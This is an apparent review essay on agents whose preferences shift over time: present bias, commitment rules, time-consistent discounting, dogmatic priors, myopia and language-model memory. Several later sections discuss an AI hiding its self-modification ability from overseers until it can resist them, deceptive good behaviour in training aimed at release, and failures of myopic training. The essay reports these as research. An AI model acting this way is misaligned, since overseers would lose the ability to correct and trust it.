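The present-biased worker's instances have different payoffs, so the best rule depends on which instance's payoff we maximize. The table compares three rules for a worker who has not yet made any effort. The last row includes the per-step factor δ but not the present bias β.

| Whose payoff counts | Work from today | Start tomorrow | Never work |
|---|---|---|---|
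| Today's instance | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's instance | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Today's instance without its present bias | 8 | 7.2 | 0 |

Tomorrow's instance prefers the first rule because it would collect the reward of 2 for today's effort, but today's instance prefers to rest for one day and have all the others work.

UDT 1.1 does not settle this disagreement, because it takes the payoff as given. If the agent permanently adopts the payoff of today's instance, it rests today and works from tomorrow on. Tomorrow's instance would rather put the work off again, but it follows the rule it inherited. The agent loses only one day's effort, so letting the first instance decide does little harm.

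Choosing rules instead of actions doesn't help if every instance chooses a new rule. Each instance selects the rule with the best payoff for itself, which is "start tomorrow", so the work never begins. The naive worker failed in the same way.

If a rule must bind all instances alike, today's instance will choose "always work", because working every day is worth 3.5 and never working is worth 0. Partial effort doesn't change the choice, since half an effort every day is worth 1.75. The restriction must also exclude rules that refer to today indirectly, such as "rest on the first day of any new plan", because tomorrow's instance could announce a new plan.

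Today's instance would therefore pick the good rule by its own preferences, but only if something has already ruled out an exception for today. It would not impose that restriction on itself, because it gains 0.1 from the exception. Judged without the present bias, working from today is the best option even if exceptions are allowed, but we would still need to explain why a present-biased instance should judge that way.

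### What should the person do?

In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) answers that an instance can reason as part of a person. She borrows the theory of *team reasoning*, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately to explain cooperation in groups. A player who reasons as a team member asks which combination of actions would be best for the team, and then does her part. When Gold applies the theory to a single life, the present instance asks, "What should I-over-time do?"

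Her example is a person who wants one biscuit with her coffee. Before and after teatime she ranks one biscuit above none, and none above two. After eating the first biscuit, she ranks two above one, and one above none. If she reasons backward, she foresees that she would eat the second biscuit, so she doesn't eat the first, although every instance would rather have one biscuit than none. An instance that identifies with the person can stop after one, because that is its part in the best plan for her.

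Identifying with the whole person differs from caring about her other instances. Gold illustrates this with Jo, who can study or rest on each of the two days before an exam. Each day of study subtracts 3, and passing adds 10, but she passes only if she studies on both days. For Jo as a whole, studying twice is worth 4, studying once −3, and resting twice 0. Two instances that care equally about all of Jo's instances could still both rest if each expected the other to.

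That danger is real only if the second instance does not know what the first did. If it knows that the first studied, and it cares equally about all of Jo's days, it will study too. It will do so even if it gives its own day three times the weight of the others, since 10 is more than 3 × 3. Team reasoning makes a difference here only if the second instance is more selfish than that.

Gold allows for such selfish instances. Suppose the first instance identifies with Jo and believes that the second has probability p of doing the same and will otherwise rest. Studying is worth 4p − 3(1 − p), so the first should study only if p is above 3/7. A team reasoner can therefore still distrust her successor, but two instances that both identify with Jo can no longer get stuck only because they expect the worst of each other.

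Expecting every instance to work out the best plan would be too demanding. Gold suggests that an early instance can act as a director, like a football coach, by making the plan and storing it in memory. On her account, an intention is such a plan, and later instances that identify with the person carry out their part. Remembering the plan may also lead an instance to identify with the person, by reminding it that the person has interests beyond the present moment.

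The evidence that people reason as a team with their future selves is indirect. Gold cites studies by Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for rewards. When the researchers weakened that feeling, people became more impatient. But as Gold's discussion implies, people who merely cared more about their future selves would behave the same way, so the results do not show that anyone reasons as a team.

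### Identity as a fence

Both UDT 1.1 and team reasoning require some instance to find the best plan. According to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, people rarely calculate this way. The post proposes that an identity (roughly, an agent's model of itself), such as the recovering alcoholic's sobriety, works as a *Schelling fence*.

A Schelling fence is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. Two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main station. A Schelling fence is a line that stands out in the same way. "No drinks at all" is such a line, but "no more than three drinks a week" isn't, because the limit could as easily have been two or four.

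With a shared identity, an instance only has to feel bound to respect the identity and believe that the other instances will respect it too. It no longer has to work through layers of beliefs about beliefs. The post compares the identity to the common ancestor around which the instances of a UDT 1.0 agent coordinate.

An agent is locally rational if each of its instances maximises expected reward given its beliefs. The post conjectures that for some classes of these agents, there is an identity that all the instances can be interpreted as respecting. The instances could then rely on this identity instead of modelling one another. The simplest such identity would be an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of actions, like a weekly routine.

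The author has not yet proved this conjecture, or even stated it precisely. He or she does not specify which classes of agents it would cover or give a general definition of an identity. The author suggests that a richer model might measure how similar two actions or instances are, so that an identity could cover more than exact repetition. The author also calls for fuller accounts of belief and credible threats, but does not provide them. Without them, the conjecture describes a habit of trust but does not explain how an agent that distrusts itself could acquire one.

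### Acting against one's present judgement

Following a rule can mean doing something one now thinks is a mistake. Andreou describes this as a dilemma in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. If a person prefers the option she committed to, the commitment seems redundant, and if she prefers something else, keeping the commitment seems irrational.

The dilemma causes little trouble for agents whose instances share a goal. Once the driver expects to drive on at the other junction, he also prefers to drive on at this one. His commitment still mattered because it changed what he expected of himself. But today's worker loses 0.1 by following the rule "always work", even if the worker is certain that all its successors will follow it too.

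The philosopher Richard Holton defends resolve by arguing that a person can rationally refuse to reopen the question. He defines a resolution as an intention to do something plus a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Gold finds this unstable. A person who remembers resolving to stop at one biscuit can infer that she probably now wants another, since she made the resolution because she expected to. If she does reconsider, Holton agrees that it would be rational for her to change her mind.

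Michael Bratman tries to help someone who has already reconsidered her plan. His example is Ann, who wants one beer with dinner and then a good book, but after the first beer would rather have a second than read. He accepts that a rational agent normally does what she judges best at the time. But Ann's point of view also includes her plans and policies, and perhaps a wish to govern her own life over time. That wish gives her a reason to bring her judgement back into line with her plan, and the regret she expects to feel strengthens that reason. Bratman doesn't claim that rationality requires this wish, so his answer helps Ann only if she has it.

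In Gold's account, an instance that resists temptation is not acting against its own ends. If it identifies with the person, stopping at one biscuit is the best means to what it wants. If it doesn't, eating another is equally rational. She concludes that instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to given ends, does not determine whether an instance should identify with the person. In the worker's case, it does not determine which row of the table to use.

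Gold raises the same difficulty for Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who argue that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns. Their argument needs a reason to count the concerns of the whole person rather than those of the present instance or of humanity. She considers Christine Korsgaard's view that people have a reason to act as one continuing agent because their projects extend over time. This is plausible for a person writing a book, but Gold points out that some projects might equally lead a person to identify with a group.

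Another defence treats a resolution as a promise to oneself. Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that someone who resolves to watch only one episode of a series tonight gains a new reason to stop after one, just as promising to meet a friend at the airport creates a reason to go. John Broome objects that, on views of this kind, people could make any action rational merely by deciding on it. Sun replies that nobody raises this problem against promises. If a person resolves to do something she has better reason not to do, the new reason is too weak to make it rational.

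The worker would need only a small reason of this kind, worth just over 0.1. But the person who receives a promise can also cancel it, as when a friend who no longer needs a lift releases the driver. If today's instance can release itself from its resolution in the same way, the resolution lasts only as long as that instance wants it to.

Other philosophers doubt that resolutions can withstand temptation at all. Alida Liberman argues that whatever tempts a person to watch another episode also gives her an apparent reason to drop her intention not to reconsider her resolution. Liberman would replace that intention with a desire not to reconsider, supported by the wish to be someone who carries out her plans. In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) applies Liberman's argument to this desire too, since temptation can overpower one desire as easily as another. An effective person also doesn't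 keep every resolution. For example, an athlete who follows a training plan too rigidly may get injured or burn out.

Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that doesn't feel it. For the worker, this would mean a weaker present bias, and raising β from 0.5 to just above 5/9 would be enough to make a rule unnecessary. But changing one's character takes time, and a present-biased person can put that off too. Andreou similarly notes that procrastinators may delay setting up a suitable precommitment device even when they sincerely want to change.

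### Rules that should have been broken

An identity can also hold an agent to a bad rule. The post describes the agent in its formal model as having a paranoid identity, since it doesn't trust itself and so keeps to a strict regimen. That identity is consistent and easy to follow, but it gives the agent far less than it could have. Charlie's idea of herself as a hard-working person likewise keeps her up late and spoils her next day's work. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that an identity can coordinate an agent's instances, but not that it makes them better off.

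Comparing rules would show that both identities are poor choices. But the comparison requires an instance to question its current rule, and the alcoholic's rule protects her partly because she doesn't question it. Charlie risks less by reconsidering her rule on a free morning than late at night, when she wants an excuse. Timing helps only if some instance can judge the rule without gaining from an exception.

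Updateless agents face another danger, because they can commit themselves to threats. Suppose an agent threatens an opponent who gives in 90 percent of the time. If the opponent gives in, the agent gains 5. If not, the agent's rule is to carry out the threat, which loses it 20. At the start, this rule has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so an updateless agent adopts it. When the threat fails, the agent still carries it out and loses 20, even though it can no longer gain anything by doing so.

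The danger grows when both sides reason this way. If two agents must divide 10 units and each has a rule of refusing any share below 8, neither gets anything. Each might have chosen a milder rule had it known about the other's, but an agent that softens its demands whenever it meets a firm opponent gives opponents a reason to be firm. The post points to a related worry about *commitment races*, in which agents rush to bind themselves before their opponents do and so choose their rules before they know enough to choose well.

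## Designing artificial agents that persist over time

The designer of an artificial agent can often choose how strongly it prefers today to tomorrow, which a person can hardly do for herself. The designer could therefore avoid the worker's problem by giving the agent a discount under which its instances never disagree. Strotz proved that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far in the future it is, only exponential discounting does this. Other discounts also work if the agent may weigh the future differently as it grows older.

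### Discounting that changes with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give each instance its own list of weights, one for every future date. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the instance at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent's plans are stable in every environment if and only if each instance's list is a scaled copy of the first:

d(k, t) = α(k)·d(1, t) for every t from k onward.

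Multiplying all the weights an agent gives to different days by the same positive number leaves its ranking of options unchanged, but any other change to the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first instance gives day 10 twice the weight of day 20, and a later instance gives it three times the weight of day 20. If the agent can have a reward of 4 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 20, the first instance compares 8 with 10 and plans to wait, but the later one compares 12 with 10 and chooses the earlier reward.

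Schemes other than exponential discounting also meet this condition. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 equally and ignores later ones never changes its plans, because all its instances use the same cutoff. An agent that always looks two steps ahead does change its plans, because its cutoff moves forward with each step.

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly the two-step agent can do. It can take a reward once, and the reward grows with every step it waits: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3. Each instance counts only the present step and the next one, and weights them equally. A naive agent always prefers the larger reward one step away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also discount this way, but Lattimore and Hutter think they rarely fail like this, presumably because few games have such payoffs.

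Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium to follow if it has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, rewards are bounded, and the distant future adds almost nothing to the total. They set all rewards after some date to zero and solve the shortened game by working backward from that date. As the date moves further away, some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium of the endless game.

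The two-step agent has exactly two such equilibria. In one, the odd-numbered instances would take the reward and the even-numbered ones would wait, so the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. The first instance takes the reward because it knows that the second would leave it to the third, which is beyond the first one's horizon. In the other equilibrium, the instances swap roles and the agent gets 2/3 at step 2. The first two instances both prefer this, and the later ones don't care, so the equilibrium that ends at step 1 is self-distrusting.

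Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first instance can choose the better equilibrium because it moves first. But waiting helps only if the second instance takes it as a sign of which equilibrium they are in, and subgame perfection doesn't guarantee that. Lattimore and Hutter note that theorists have given surprisingly little attention to how such players would choose an equilibrium, and see this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

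A designer does not need to make an agent's instances perfectly consistent. When later instances change the plan, the first instance loses at most about the sum of the differences between the instances' weights, so rounding errors do little harm. But in some environments the loss comes close to this limit, and a small shift in the weights at every step can add up over a long life.

### A machine that cannot rely on its later self

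Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, warn against assuming that a highly capable machine would discount future rewards consistently. Their example is a machine that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Such an agent "cannot automatically trust its future self" to carry out its plans.

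Miller and Yampolskiy consider time inconsistency almost certain in a machine whose preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, since most ways of discounting are inconsistent. But the proportion of possible discount functions that are inconsistent is weak evidence of which ones a training process would favour. Lattimore and Hutter's result also implies that a machine that was only slightly inconsistent would lose little.

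A machine that can rewrite itself could remove the conflict by dividing each reward by 1 + t + m, where t is the number of days until the reward and m is the number of days since the rewrite. If it made this change on Monday, Tuesday's instance would divide Tuesday's reward by 2 and Wednesday's by 3, just as Monday's did, and would wait for Wednesday's. Each date keeps its relative weight, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. The instance that makes the rewrite imposes its preferences on all the later ones.

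Miller and Yampolskiy also explain why a machine might not change its own goals. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike them. It may hide the ability from its overseers until it is strong enough to resist them. It might instead bind its successor by making it less intelligent or less well informed. The successor would know that its predecessor had been the better judge, so it might follow the old plan. This works only if the earlier instance can foresee most of the situations its successor will face. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose a machine's preferences to choose consistent ones.

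### A learner that never tests its fear

Consistent preferences do not help an agent that expects to be punished by its environment for any change in its behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a learning agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, revises these probabilities with experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it, but theorists have used it as a model of ideal learning.

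Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, however foolish. They then add a hypothesis and give it most of the probability. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but every reward is 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. They call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The designer of the prior picks a small number ε and weights the punishing hypothesis and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.1, the agent gives the punishing hypothesis a probability of 10/11. A departure is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward at every step in an ordinary world.

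The theorem says that if the agent has followed the policy so far, and continuing to follow it is worth more than ε under the ordinary prior, then the policy's next action is the only optimal one. The agent may depart from the policy only when continuing to follow it is worth almost nothing.

Experience does not weaken the fear, because both hypotheses predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys. The probability therefore stays at 10/11. The agent also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. If that policy guesses only one in three digits of a binary sequence correctly, the agent will keep following it forever, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

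The agent that feared its successors could have dismissed the threat by reasoning that no later instance would want to carry it out. AIXI can't use this reasoning, because it expects the punishment to come from its environment, which has no preferences. Sharing goals with its later instances and perfectly foreseeing its own later choices would not change that expectation.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result beyond AIXI by pairing every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows its policy but penalizes any departure from it, and by weighting the twin far more heavily. Leike and Hutter name an exception for environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, provided it looks further ahead over time.

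A dogmatic prior has to be built around a particular policy. Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but they know of no neutral standard that would exclude dogmatic priors. A designer who gives a learner strong initial beliefs therefore cannot count on experience to correct the bad ones.

Deliberate exploration can correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a learner by Lattimore that sometimes acts only to gain information. Whatever its prior, the average gap between its performance and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero over time. To close this gap, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. The guarantee also doesn't protect it from traps, because an agent that has fallen into one meets the standard by doing as well as possible inside it.

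*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling* as another remedy. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it for a while. With ε at 0.1, it would at first act as if its fear were unfounded in about one draw in eleven. If the fear were justified, one such draw would be enough to ruin the agent.

An agent that cares only about its next reward resists the threat in the digit-guessing task without needing to explore. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

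### Agents that should not cooperate across time

Some researchers want artificial agents to be short-sighted for a different reason. A system in training might behave well only so that its developers release it, and then pursue other aims. To do this, it would have to give up something now for the benefit of its later instances, so trust between instances, which would have helped the worker and the dieter, is a danger here. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an online forum, discusses agents that give no weight to future rewards, in the hope that they would have no reason to deceive anyone.

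In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised a simple test of whether a learner is short-sighted in this sense. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous step. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one, which it cannot see.

| Action at the previous step | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
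|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always subtracts 0.5 from the present reward and adds 1 to the next one, the same proportions as in the worker's effort. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. But the designers set the learner to maximise only its present reward, like a worker whose β is 0, so it should defect every time. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

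Learners passed the test when trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated on the previous step, which tends to raise its current reward, so the method copies it. Cooperation became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

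Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In one, learners learned to cooperate when an outer layer of training rewarded their total over several steps, but not when it counted only one step. The other used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, without an outer layer. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its estimate for cooperating could therefore be as high as its estimate for defecting, even though cooperating lowered the immediate reward.

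This learner behaves rather like the driver who takes his choice at one junction as evidence about his choice at the other. It does so without any theory of evidence, because its averages mix the effect of the present action with that of the previous one. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not make an agent short-sighted if the training method can pick up the connection in some other way.

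Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. The learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each learner's investment benefits the next one to arrive. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the basic methods, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in one setting with a small population and very frequent copying.

In a more realistic case, a simulated news service, readers became more interested in the kinds of article the system showed them, and readers who disliked its choices used it less. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and the remedy, context swapping, did not prevent this. The simulation had such changes built in, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can strengthen them.

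### Why short-sightedness is hard to guarantee

Even an agent that cares only about the present may cooperate with its other instances if it reasons about them. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. A short-sighted agent should press the button unless it infers that its predecessor reasoned as it does. In that case, its predecessor probably made the same choice, so pressing would leave the agent with −9 and refraining would leave it with 0. It therefore refrains for the sake of its own present reward.

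An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have the same effect. Suppose a press penalises every instance after step 1,000 instead of the next one. The agent will refrain from pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past step 1,000. A system that cannot tell training from release might behave well in training for a similar reason.

Short-sightedness also does not determine what the agent wants. An agent could have the immediate goal of leaving the button alone, and every possible sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. According to the post, such goals are unlikely to matter in practice, but because they are possible, knowing that an agent is short-sighted never proves that it is safe.

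The post therefore calls for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent following it would defect against its own copies, break its side of any bargain with them, never doubt where it is, and never make itself into another kind of agent. An ordinary causal reasoner meets some of these requirements but not the last, because it can often gain by becoming an agent that keeps bargains.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes an agent that assumes its choice has no influence on any other decision, whether by a person or by its own later instances. The agent may still care about the future. In one test, it cannot tell whether it is in training or already released. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the run, while defecting after release earns 4. A causal reasoner may cooperate in the hope of earning the 4 points later. The LCDT agent always defects, so its overseers catch it in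 training.

The same assumption, that its successors' actions are fixed, would free an LCDT agent from the threat of endless zeros. It would play 2 at every step and get the full 20. But the assumption would also remove the worker's useful rule, "always work, or never work again", which holds only because each instance believes that its lapse would change what the others do. With β at 0.5, an LCDT worker would expect a loss of 0.1 from today's effort, so it would stay idle forever.

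Another drawback described in the post is that an LCDT agent could not ask a person to open a door, because it would believe the request had no effect. The protection also disappears if the agent's model of the world describes a person as a mechanism rather than as someone who makes decisions. According to the post, such agents would probably be useful mainly for simulating other systems.

### Language models and their other sessions

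A language model that works in separate sessions resembles a series of instances, since a later session may have access only to what an earlier one recorded. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether such a model cooperates with its earlier or later sessions. The closest studies examine either players that act at the same time or stored notes.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, a model received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A model gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points instead of 10. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or as the model itself. The second description was false in these games, because GPT-4o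 played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

When both players were told to put the common good first, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if they were also told they were playing against themselves. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, the paper's table shows increases of 2 to 3 points, although its text describes a decrease. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons, and most differences shrank to less than half a point. The effect of telling a model that it is playing against itself therefore seems to depend heavily on wording.

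The length of an agent's record of past play can also affect how often it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma 87 percent of the time with no history and 25 percent with the longest one. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time at every length.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied trust in stored notes in four Qwen3 models of different sizes. In a typical task, the model has to book a meeting room. A current calendar entry names Room B, and an outdated note names Room A. The smallest model followed a plain outdated note 19 percent of the time, and the other three almost never did. When the researchers made the note look more recent and more plausible, the smallest model followed it 63 percent of the time and the largest every time.

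Dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry produced most of the effect. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them, which would often be sensible when dates are accurate. The researchers wrote the notes themselves and found similar errors with text not labelled as a memory. The study therefore measures trust in text that looks recent more than trust in an earlier session.

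*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) comes closer, because its agents write their own notes. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a user makes a claim in a first chat and the agent decides what to save. In a follow-up chat, the agent sees only those notes. An agent that gives in to a user's mistaken claim and saves it can mislead its later sessions for as long as the note remains. Strongly instructing the agent not to save such claims brought errors in the follow-up chat back to the level seen without lasting notes.

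This tests what happens when a later session relies on a bad note, but not whether that session would trust the same note less if it came from a stranger. A test of cooperation could split the two steps of the hidden-effort task between two sessions of the same model, and vary whether the first session can leave a note for the second.
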